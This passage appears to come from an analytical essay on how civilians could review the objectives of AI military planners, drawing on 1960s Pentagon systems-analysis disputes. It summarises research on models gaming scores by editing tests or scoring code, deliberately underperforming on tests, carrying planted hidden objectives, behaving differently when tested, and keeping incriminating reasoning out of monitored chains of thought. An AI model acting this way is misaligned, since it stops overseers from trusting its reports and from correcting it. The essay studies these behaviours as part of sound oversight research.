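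DASH-2 provides an example involving errors, though not values. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. In a batch of 6,000, that would cut invalid recommendations from about 1,800 to fewer than 600. Without the fix, a reviewer would have had to reject the other 1,200 or so one at a time.

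This works only if people can read the rule, which is doubtful for a trained network, and if the rule stays the same long enough for them to review it. In the May 2026 experiment, the developers sat behind the crews and changed the software in response to complaints. Henley credits this with a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week. It is a sensible way to build software, but a reviewer who approved the rule in the first week might have known little about the one in use a week later.

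The Air Force also wants to be able to replace one company's tool with another's. With three interchangeable tools for each of the three functions, there would be 27 combinations. Reviewing each tool separately could miss how they interact. If the first tool discards a cautious action, the third can't build a plan around that action, however much weight it gives to saving aircraft. The DASH-2 programs also adjusted their rankings to "the evolving situation," so a reviewer would have to check how the rankings change as well as the initial rankings.

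Reviewers who check the rule therefore still need to read plans, but they can read far fewer. The wrong sensor in General Claude's example might not show up in a scoring formula, but a test case with bad weather could expose it. Fifty cases chosen to cover bad weather, heavy losses and close choices between plans would take just over four hours to read, and the reviewers could repeat the review whenever the software changed. They would still miss any problem that nobody had thought to test for.

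An experiment could help settle how well each method works. Researchers could plant two faults in a planner, one that makes some plans impossible to carry out and another that gives aircraft losses no weight. Given equal time, one group of officers would review the plans and another would review the rule and its test cases, as the number of plans rose from 10 to 300 to 6,000. If the second group kept finding the missing weight on aircraft losses as the volume grew, the optimists would have good evidence. If that group missed it even with the formula in front of them, the number of plans would not be the main problem.

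The published DASH results concern speed, quantity and viability, which don't show whether anyone would notice a bad criterion. The researchers could probably test this, since they already collect data on operators' performance and workload.

### Months and minutes

Lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping review in force planning, which decides what a country will buy over several years. A person working forty hours a week could have checked 6,000 options between the July and November drafts of the 1965 memorandum, with about three weeks to spare. An AI planner could produce another 6,000 every hour, but the Secretary doesn't have to ask for them. He can also forbid changes to the formula until the budget is finished.

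More options may reach force planners anyway. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform wargames, which the services use to test future forces. If games become easy to run, an official may feel obliged to circulate the results of thousands, and his colleagues would have McNeil's complaint on a larger scale. Faster games would not shorten the weeks in which the services read a draft and object to it unless somebody decided to cut that time.

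A crisis leaves less time, but the amount varies. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before he announced the naval quarantine of Cuba. That would be long enough to compare several plans and argue about the criterion for choosing among them. The battle managers in the DASH experiments had minutes. For decisions that fast, civilians can examine the criterion only in advance.

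But a weight approved in advance may be wrong by the time it is used. An air force that can spare aircraft in March may need every one of them in June. Civilians could therefore approve a range for w instead of a single number, and require the software to refer a choice to a person whenever the recommendation changes within that range. Suppose they approve values from 0.5 to 1. The recommendation switches between plans A and B when w is two-thirds, so a person has to choose between them. If the software also finds plan C from the earlier example, it can recommend C without referring the choice to a person, because C is at least as good as A and B throughout the range.

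If two of the 20 problems in an hour produced a disagreement of this kind, a commander would answer two questions instead of reading 6,000 plans. The method depends on the estimates being right and the formula including everything that matters. A busy commander would also have a reason to narrow the range, because a narrower range produces fewer questions. The civilians who approved the range would therefore need to control any later change to it.

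## Whether a learned objective can be read

Civilians who approve a range of values for w also need to know that the planner uses a value in that range. Paxson's critics could read his three ratios in the bomber study, but nobody can find w by reading a trained planner's parameters.

### Request, reward and learned objective

People who ask what an AI planner is trying to do may mean the request, the training reward or the learned objective. The request is what the user asks for, such as "destroy as many targets as possible while keeping losses acceptable." The training reward is the score the developers used to adjust the system, perhaps one point per target destroyed minus half a point per aircraft lost. The learned objective is what the system favors when it chooses a plan. A minister can read the request, and developers can usually disclose the reward, although for a language model it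 may combine several kinds of rating, but even the developers have to infer the learned objective.

An invented example shows how a learned objective can differ from both the request and the reward. Suppose that in the training simulator, all the well-defended targets were more than 500 kilometers from base. A planner could save aircraft by learning to avoid defenses or by learning to avoid long flights. Both habits would earn the same reward, so a high score in training wouldn't show which one the planner had learned. The air force then uses the planner in a region where the defenses are right behind the border. If it learned to avoid long flights, it will send aircraft straight into those defenses, even though the request was to limit losses and the reward penalized losses.

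Nyrup's skin-lesion program went wrong in this way when it learned to look for rulers. The South Korean war-game model could too. It would learn from plans that officers had picked as best, and it might learn to recognize how a confident officer writes a plan rather than what those officers valued in one.

### When the score goes up and the work doesn't improve

Specification gaming usually starts from a gap between what a model is asked to do and what is scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents cases found by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR gave models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring, after trying the tasks on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. The newest models still tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of the answer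 that METR used to check their work, and they often succeeded. One task asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for graphics chips, and a score obtained by these means does not measure the program's speed.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper about cheating on cybersecurity tests, cites METR's figures of 0.7 percent of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30 percent on research engineering. So an army that saw almost no cheating when it tested a planner on supply schedules could not assume the same for air campaigns. The models also showed awareness that their users didn't want this behavior, so they had not simply misunderstood the request. The paper also cites a Palisade Research experiment in which o3, facing a stronger chess opponent, hacked the game environment in 88 percent of runs. This is worrying for military planning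 because commanders may most want a clever plan when no honest plan would win.

Newer models still have the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in the scoring, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. In four pairs of open models, training a model to reason at length raised the rate by 32 to 170 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. Common countermeasures applied when the model is used reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

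Developers can do more by repairing the test. *Every Model Cheats* cites another benchmark in which hardening the environment cut exploits by 87.7 percent and the newest Claude models had an exploit rate of zero. But such repairs work best on software flaws, and a war simulator that counts decoys as targets may have secure code.

### Questioning an analyst and questioning a model

Nobody could read a RAND analyst's mind either. The formula in a report showed what the analyst had counted, but not why. The analysts had a client to please and careers to think about, and if Hitch was right that his colleagues seized on the first payoff function that came to mind, many of them could not have given a good reason for their choice.

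Critics could, however, question him about it. At Wohlstetter's briefings on the air base study, an officer could ask why the costs came out as they did or what would happen if the enemy struck first. If his answer differed from the previous week's, someone might remember. His answers could also conflict with his drafts, his calculations or what his co-authors said, and he had a reputation to lose.

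An officer can also ask a language model why it chose plan A, and it will give an explanation. But the model generates that explanation much as it generated the plan, so the explanation may be plausible without being what led the model to choose plan A. People also invent reasons after the fact, but an officer can check an analyst's explanation against other people's accounts and written records.

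One advantage of a model over a human analyst is that a minister's staff could give it the same choice repeatedly, changing one number each time, as with the algorithms that Kleinberg and colleagues discussed. The staff would learn more from the pattern of its choices than from its explanation of them.

### Working out w from choices

Economists call this method revealed preference. As *Utility Engineering* (2025) explains, it requires choices that are complete and transitive. Choices are complete if the chooser can compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equal. They are transitive if a chooser that ranks one plan above a second, and the second above a third, also ranks the first above the third. Choices that meet both conditions fit a utility function, a score that is higher for whatever the chooser ranks higher. The choices don't settle the exact form of that function, so to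 get a value for w, the staff have to assume a formula, such as the one for plans A and B.

Suppose the staff offer the planner three pairs of plans. To say that it "prefers" one plan means only that it picks it.

| Plan it picks | Plan it rejects | Working | Implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 targets, 40 lost | B: 70 targets, 10 lost | 90 − 40w > 70 − 10w | w below 2/3 |
| 90 targets, 30 lost | 100 targets, 50 lost | 90 − 30w > 100 − 50w | w above 1/2 |
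| 60 targets, none lost | 80 targets, 20 lost | 60 > 80 − 20w | w above 1 |

After two answers, the staff could tell the minister that w was between a half and two-thirds. The third answer requires w to be above 1, so no single weight fits all three choices.

The planner may have answered at random, in which case it will sometimes give the other answer if asked the third question again. If it keeps giving the same answer, the formula is probably wrong. Perhaps the planner treats a plan with no losses as special. Suppose w is 0.6 and the planner also takes 10 points off any plan that loses at least one aircraft. The plans it picked then score 56, 62 and 60, and the plans it rejected score 54, 60 and 58, so this formula fits all three answers.

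Other formulas would also fit the planner's past choices, so the staff need to test this one with a choice that could prove it wrong. They could offer the planner one plan that hits 62 targets and loses one aircraft, and another that hits 60 and loses none. The new formula scores these plans 51.4 and 60, so if it is right, the planner will pick the plan without losses. If the planner picks the other plan, the formula is wrong. With enough terms, a formula can fit almost any list of past choices, so the minister should trust one only after it has predicted choices that the staff did not use to build it.

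An answer that doesn't fit a single w isn't necessarily a mistake, either. A minister might give up 20 targets to be able to announce that every crew came home. If so, her own choices wouldn't fit a single w, and the planner's answers would be closer to her preferences than the simple formula was.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did something similar with investments. They had twelve models choose between assets, each with a stated average return and a stated risk, and estimated one number for how much return each model would give up to avoid risk. That number plays the same role as w. The models almost never picked an asset with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative, and their rankings were close to perfectly transitive. All twelve were averse to risk, but by different amounts, so the portfolio depended on which company's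 model chose it.

But moving an option to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favored it, and so could adding a third asset that nobody should want. Buchanan and Foster found that these changes altered the model's choice only when it ranked two options nearly equally. A minister may care most about those cases. If a planner's w is near two-thirds, the order in which an officer lists plans A and B could decide which one the planner recommends.

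They also trained one open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. A defense ministry might do the same to install a w that civilians had approved. The test was much easier than planning a campaign, since each option was two numbers and the model answered with a single letter. The result is still encouraging evidence that a preference can be deliberately put into a model and then measured.

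Preferences measured this way may not carry over to other work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings to these choices, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other documents, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. When the model had ranked that outcome high, judges preferred its work 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt directly urged the model to try hard, judges preferred its work 77 percent of the time.

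This is weaker evidence against measuring w than it looks, because a planner that compares plans is doing the same kind of task as the test. But it does suggest caution about planners that write plans from scratch, since one whose choices imply a w of 0.6 might not write the plans that w would favor.

The closest experiment to the war room is *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). It cast 20 models as the leader of a country deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each case gave a high or low value for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model judged all 32 combinations ten times under each of two conditions, for a total of 12,800 answers. By comparing the answers, the experimenters could estimate how much weight each factor carried, as Lushenko did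 with officers' trust in AI. The finding in the title is a problem for anyone who wants to measure w before buying a planner. If models judge differently during a test of their values, the weights measured in the test may not be the ones they use later.

### Civilian targets in simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined what models would strike when not told how much civilian harm to accept. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 because all three companies had links to American defense work. He ran 90 simulations, 30 for each model. In each simulation, a single model played all six unnamed countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Ten of each model's simulations were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with everything else the same.

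Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ran from diplomatic messages to missile strikes. Five of the strikes hit military targets. Another five hit dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both armies and civilians. The last five hit purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects, so Drinkall treats those strikes as crossing a red line. Dual-use strikes may be lawful if the attacker takes precautions and the expected harm is proportionate.

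He used four measures. Two count the civilian strikes and the dual-use strikes in a simulation. For the other two, he gave every civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks of the past ten years. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30, a commercial airport as 64 and a residential city as 221. He then calculated the average expected casualties for a model's strikes and the highest number for a single strike in each simulation.

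| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 | about 2 in 3 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

The last two rows cover only civilian and dual-use strikes. All three models hit civilian targets at least some of the time, and the expected harm per strike rose for each as the war went on. Across the models, it rose from 16.5 casualties in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The region made little difference.

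Some of the gaps between models may be due to chance. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Gemini and Llama was statistically reliable. Llama's figure of 3.47 had a 95 percent interval of 2.03 to 4.91. Llama also chose more harmful strikes than GPT-4o, both on average and at worst. The models did not differ reliably in how often they hit dual-use targets.

Drinkall acknowledges that his results have limits. Half the actions on his list involved force, which may have encouraged the models to use it. The casualty figures are rough, and he has no human players for comparison. The models were off-the-shelf products without military training, and newer ones have since replaced them. Six countries with three actions per turn could take up to 252 actions over 14 turns, so even Llama's civilian strikes came to little more than 1 percent of the maximum. An officer who read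 a few dozen of Llama's moves could easily have missed them.

His measures also don't give a trade-off weight, because they record a strike's likely harm but not the military gain the model predicted. A model that hits a railway station may give little weight to harming civilians, or it may have predicted that the station would decide the war. To tell which, a researcher would have to keep the target the same and vary the gain, as in the three choices above.

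The study supports Drinkall's conclusion that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. He mentions that in Afghanistan in 2008, a strike in a town reportedly needed approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense if planners expected 35 civilian casualties. On Drinkall's scale, a strike on any of the five civilian targets would exceed that limit, and a strike on any of the dual-use ones would not. Citizens may find 35 appalling, but they can read the number and ask who chose it. A procurement officer who buys Llama instead of Gemini also gets a different tolerance for civilian harm, but no number in the contract shows it.

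### Asking the same question twice

Inferring w from choices assumes that a model gives roughly the same answer each time. An early test, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), raised doubts about this. The researchers gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked them to say in their own words what the president should do. For each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored how far the answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping in synonyms produced a score of about 0.08, and changing a text's meaning produced 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference.

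All five models were inconsistent by this standard. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. Some of this variation came from a setting that makes a model's wording partly random. But most of the models could vary even more when the researchers turned that randomness off and rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

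A newer and much larger test shows that the problem remains. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country the model advised and how the prompt described the danger. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, which has contracts to build planning software for the Pentagon.

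In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend restraint, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or use. A model's five answers to the same prompt all matched only 43 percent of the time. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, and 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most of the nuclear recommendations were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers.

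Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes answers partly random, so a user could reduce some of the variation by changing it. They also collected no answers from human experts, who might disagree with one another just as much. But a president who hears two advisers disagree knows the question is hard. If she asks a model once, she gets a single confident answer and can't tell that the next run would have produced a different one.

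Asking a planner the same question several times and taking the majority answer makes the result steadier. If a planner picks plan A in 70 percent of runs, a majority vote over five runs will pick plan A about 84 percent of the time. But voting doesn't improve a bad criterion. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of the answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The difference may be reasonable, since the two countries have different forces and doctrines. When the models could write their own recommendation, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Even so, a weight measured for one country may not hold for another.

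*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) used a different kind of test, in which three models played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers. Part of the difference may be that it was advising on single decisions rather than playing out a contest. A test made up of single questions could miss how a planner behaves ten days into a crisis.

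### What auditors can find

Researchers can also look for a learned objective directly. They test how well this works by planting one in a model and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and three of four teams of human investigators found it. This is the most encouraging result so far, though four teams and one model are a small sample.

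In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it would not readily admit to. One behavior that would worry a defense ministry was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model with various tools, then made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

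The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had a second AI write many varied prompts for the suspect model and collected the answers. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did less well. They raised the success rate from about 40 to 47 percent on average on the models easiest to audit, and lowered it on some of the harder ones. Sometimes a tool found the right clue, but the investigator didn't see what it meant.

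The interpretability tools helped in some cases. One planted behavior was a bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation. A tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognizable topics pointed to government and regulation, and success rose to 8 of 16. But two of the tools that only prompt the model did better, with 15 of 16.

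These rates are probably optimistic for a defense ministry. The investigator knew that each model had something to find, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. A minister with ten suspicions about her planner would have to work out which one to believe. Average success also ranged from 51 percent for the easiest group of models to 22 percent for the hardest, depending on how the researchers had trained them, and nobody knows which group a real planner would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether success with planted behaviors carries over to those that arise by themselves.

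*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a search for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, gives a further reason to discount some of the encouraging results. Several techniques looked promising only after the game was over, when the researchers knew which models had been underperforming. According to the paper, this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked beforehand.

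None of these audits tried to estimate a number. An auditor who reports that a planner "cares too little about losses" has found something important, but a minister needs to know whether w is 0.1 or 0.5. Researchers could test whether auditors can estimate w by training several planners with different weights and not telling the auditors what they are. Buchanan and Foster's success in installing attitudes to risk suggests that this experiment is feasible for simple choices. If auditors could estimate w in those cases, they could move on to planners that write whole campaigns.

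### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the closest equivalent to an analyst's working papers for a reviewer who wants to know why a planner chose plan A. It might include a remark that 40 aircraft is too many to lose, or that the extra targets are worth the losses. It doesn't prove why the planner chose the plan, but the reviewer can check it against the planner's choices.

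This source of evidence has recently become less dependable. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 3 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

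OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It also found Astra better behaved overall than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. A model can therefore become more obedient and harder to check at the same time. This is awkward for civilian control, because a minister has to trust the people who measured the improvement. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models that don't depend on the written reasoning.

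Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design feature. They worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

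A military buyer could refuse to use a planner whose reasoning its own staff can't read, or it could accept a less capable planner with readable reasoning for decisions in which the weight given to lives matters most. Either way, its staff would need to compare the planner's reasoning with its choices. If a planner writes that losses are its main concern and then picks plan A over plan B, they can point out that it has valued an aircraft at less than two-thirds of a target.

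## Whether rivals would still challenge the analysis

Comparing a planner's reasoning with its choices is tedious, so someone needs a strong reason to do it. In the 1960s, the people who searched hardest for flaws in an analysis were often those who stood to lose from it. An admiral whose ship scored badly had a reason to find out how the Secretary's analysts had scored it, and he had a staff to write the reply. If the admiral and the Secretary rely on the same AI planner, the admiral may never challenge the analysis.

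### The nuclear carrier

One well-documented dispute concerned the engines of an aircraft carrier, CVA-67. *Uses and Limitations of Systems Analysis*, Whitehead's doctoral thesis at MIT (1967), followed it through the memoranda that the Navy and McNamara exchanged. The Navy had wanted a nuclear ship, but McNamara asked Congress for an oil-fired one, and Congress funded it. In January 1963, after the Atomic Energy Commission reported a better reactor, Navy Secretary Fred Korth tried to reopen the decision. He listed the advantages of nuclear power, such as sustained high speed, without estimating how much any of them was worth.

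McNamara wanted the best military result for a given expenditure. He asked the Navy to start with 15 conventional carrier task forces and design two nuclear fleets, one as effective as the conventional force and one as expensive. The Navy was to do this with four and with eight escorts per carrier, then repeat both cases with a limit on the escorts' size. He also asked what assumptions were needed for the nuclear fleet to be better at equal cost.

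The Navy turned to the Center for Naval Analyses, a nonprofit that did research for the Navy. The Center found no reasonable assumptions under which the nuclear fleet came out ahead at equal cost, at least on the measures it used. The Navy rejected the study, partly because the study did not "reflect a consensus or even a majority opinion." Whitehead summed up the Navy's attitude as "decision-makers are to decide, studies are to justify."

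A Navy office then produced its own score from ten factors, including response time, number of aircraft and a catch-all that covered "advancement of technology." The conventional carrier got 1.0 on every factor, and the nuclear carrier got a number relative to that. The office multiplied each number by a weight, and the weights totaled 100 percent. By this method, the nuclear task force was 1.21 times as effective as the conventional one but cost only 1.03 times as much. On these figures, five nuclear task forces could do the work of six conventional ones for less money.

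A simplified version of the Navy's calculation shows how much the result depended on the weights. If the nuclear ship scores 1.5 on endurance and 1.0 on everything else, its total is 1 + 0.5e, where e is the weight on endurance. A weight of 42 percent gives the Navy's 1.21, and the ship is worth its extra cost at any weight above 6 percent. As long as the nuclear ship scores at least 1.0 on every factor, no weights can make it less effective than the other ship. Whitehead found that the Navy had put the heaviest weights on the factors where the two ships differed most.

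McNamara objected to what the score left out. Six conventional carriers would have 20 percent more aircraft than five nuclear ones. The Navy's own studies showed that after five days at sea, a conventional carrier would be only about four hours behind a nuclear one. With fewer carriers to cover the same oceans, a nuclear carrier might also start farther away and arrive later. McNamara kept the oil-fired design. The next day Korth asked him to reconsider, his fourth attempt in nine months.

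The exchange revealed both criteria, which Korth's original list had not, but it didn't produce a good analysis. McNamara's staff was too small to finish a full study in time, and Whitehead thought that, organizational factors aside, one could have justified either decision. He also saw a tactical reason for McNamara's choice: an unsatisfied Navy would keep working on the larger question of how to power the future fleet. The Pentagon later decided to make the next carrier and its successors nuclear. By then a cheaper two-reactor plant had brought the extra cost down to around the $25 million to $50 million that McNamara had told Congress he would accept. The Navy's follow-up study still did not address McNamara's main questions.

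### What the rivals hid

In other disputes, too, the two sides used different criteria. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the Secretary's office, McNamara's analysts calculated in 1961 that the price of 45 more B-52 bombers would buy 250 Minuteman missiles or six Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. They then compared how many targets each force could destroy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *1964*, an article on the bomber debate, gives the Air Force's criterion as "clear military superiority," which the Air Force believed required a mix of bombers and missiles to preserve strategic options. Counting targets per dollar leaves out the value of those options, while "superiority" sets no limit on how much to buy.

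Time reported that the Air Force wanted 150 of the RS-70, a version of the B-70 bomber, by 1970 at a cost of about $10 billion. McNamara doubted that its radar would work. McNamara (1962) also argued in an off-the-record briefing that only the Air Force had consistently supported the B-70. The other services had their own budgets to protect, so their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence against the plane. *The Quest for an Advanced Manned Strategic Bomber* (Nalty, 1966), an official Air Force history, records that three successive chiefs of staff gave a new bomber top priority without getting permission to develop one, which shows that a rival with a strong motive can persist for years without winning.

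The services learned to argue in McNamara's terms. In 1961, the Joint Chiefs sent him a plan for nuclear forces in which they disagreed about every major weapon. He asked them to try again, but they sent back the same split views, so he circulated his analysts' draft instead. By 1963, the Chiefs' yearly plan had adopted his format and compared alternative packages of forces. But according to the official history, the services often invented categories to fit data that supported goals they had already chosen. One Air Force general said, "Our program is cost-effective no matter what the cost." By 1967, military leaders had a similar complaint about Enthoven's drafts, many of which seemed to them to justify force levels that his office had already picked.

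Congress could question the analysts from outside the Pentagon. The Senate's Subcommittee on National Security and International Operations published two days of Enthoven's testimony in *Planning, programming, budgeting* (1967). Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022) reprints a 1967 exchange about the TFX, a fighter-bomber that McNamara wanted the Air Force and Navy to share. Senator Henry Jackson recalled that the Pentagon had promised that sharing the plane would save a billion dollars, and asked why it hadn't first tested the idea with systems analysis. Enthoven replied that the decision rested on a "common sense judgment" that the two services' needs were similar enough.

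The blogger, who is hostile to Enthoven, doubts this account, and the Navy did drop its version of the plane a year later. But if Enthoven was right, Jackson had discovered that the key choice in the largest military purchase up to that time had not come from systems analysis. Jackson also had a local interest, since he represented Washington State, the home of Boeing, which had lost the contract.

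Other members of Congress were less useful as critics. Senator Karl Mundt thought Congress was the "wrong arena" for choosing weapons because its members were not experts. Acquisition Talk's *If Congress doesn’t make multi-billion dollar weapon decisions, who should?* (2021) quotes Enthoven and Smith's response that some members didn't seem to want the information the Pentagon now offered them. In 1968, Representative Porter Hardy called Enthoven the most dangerous man in government if, as he had heard, the analyses had no significant military input. Hardy was objecting to who did the weighing, and he didn't reveal what the weights were.

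Rivals could also settle their differences without exposing flaws in the analysis. Whitehead writes that until 1964 the Army and the Air Force largely negotiated how much airlift the country "required." He thought officials often found it easier to offer a concession than to persuade everyone that a plan was efficient, and easier to agree on a plan than on its purpose. When the Secretary's office developed a method for choosing between ships and aircraft to move troops, the services accepted it. Whitehead suspected that they might have questioned the method more if it had not recommended some of both.

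Even so, Whitehead valued the Navy's biased contribution to that study. Navy analysts had asked whether the required forces could arrive within 30 days, a test that favored ships because it gave aircraft no credit for delivering troops on the third day. McNamara's analysts probably leaned toward aircraft, and the Navy's persistence forced them to take ships seriously. Whitehead concluded that when analysis and intuition agree, it is often useful for an outsider to argue the opposite case.

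### One model for many staffs

AI planners could remove some of this opposition. One model can serve many staffs, as Maven already serves both an Army corps and Central Command, so they may all start from the same ranking. A model has no service or career to protect, and it won't make a fourth attempt after the Secretary has rejected three unless somebody keeps prompting it.

Enthoven might have regarded the lack of a career as an advantage. He thought that rank and discipline left officers little intellectual independence, while his civilians had no predetermined position to promote. The carrier dispute supports him in part, since the Center for Naval Analyses had less at stake than the Navy and did the better study. But McNamara's office did not receive that study until November, a month after his decision. Before then, it had learned only some of the methods and results, through informal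 contacts. The Navy's weaker study reached McNamara in September because Korth wanted him to have it.

An obvious remedy is to give each staff a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much models differ. In two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one covering 349 models and the other 71, they looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer on 42 percent of these questions in the first collection and 60 percent in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed on about 13 and 33 percent.

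In the second collection, a reviewer who looked for disagreements between two models would notice about 40 of every 100 questions that both got wrong, compared with 67 if the errors were random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. If this pattern holds for newer models, an army that replaces two mediocre planners with two excellent ones will have fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder to find by comparing the two planners' answers.

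Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates whom every firm should reject, and some firms drew the same model. Even so, the result shows how 20 separate offices might all overlook the same unusual plan.

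Planning is closer to writing than to a multiple-choice test. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's answers did. This is a reason to expect several models to propose similar courses of action, though neither study tested military plans.

Models may also share a way of thinking about war. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who teach at Norway's military staff college, distinguish several traditions. Anglo-American planners break the enemy down into capabilities and vulnerabilities to find a decisive point of attack, the "center of gravity." German military thought relies more on a commander's judgment of where to concentrate forces as the battle develops. Soviet planners aimed for sustained pressure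 on the enemy's whole system. Sookermany and Slensvik argue that current AI tools best suit the center-of-gravity approach, because it benefits from finding patterns and mapping networks.

Teachers observed that student teams in their exercises often settled quickly on similar plans when they followed standard procedures. Teams that spent longer on the problem, for example by asking what kept the enemy fighting, reached different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. These are observations, not measurements, and the students' conformity came from the procedures rather than AI. An officer can also ask a language model for a plan in the Soviet tradition. But if every staff starts with the same American template, buying a second company's model won't change that.

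### Setting models against each other

Different AI models may be better at challenging each other on values than on facts. Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on questions that mostly had a correct answer, but the trade-off weight w has no correct value. The models in Buchanan and Foster's study differed in their aversion to risk, and those in Drinkall's study differed in how often they struck civilian targets. So two AI planners might make the same mistake about enemy air defenses and still disagree about how many aircraft to risk.

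Suppose one company's planner behaves as if w were 0.5 and another's as if it were 0.8. The first recommends plan A and the second plan B, and this disagreement usefully warns a minister that her choice depends on the value of an aircraft. If the second planner's w were 0.6, both would recommend plan A, and she might take their agreement as confirmation. But they may agree only because their developers produced similar weights, and if she would give up a whole target to save an aircraft, plan A is wrong for her.

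Staff can also instruct a model to argue against the recommended plan. McNamara spent months trying to learn what anyone would have to assume for the nuclear fleet to be better. A program with a written formula can answer such a question in seconds by trying a range of values for w. The model's critique could also include the objection that the formula leaves out civilian deaths. Unlike an admiral, the model has no pride to protect, so it can make the best case for each side in turn. This is an improvement on the 1960s, when a good counter-study took a summer.

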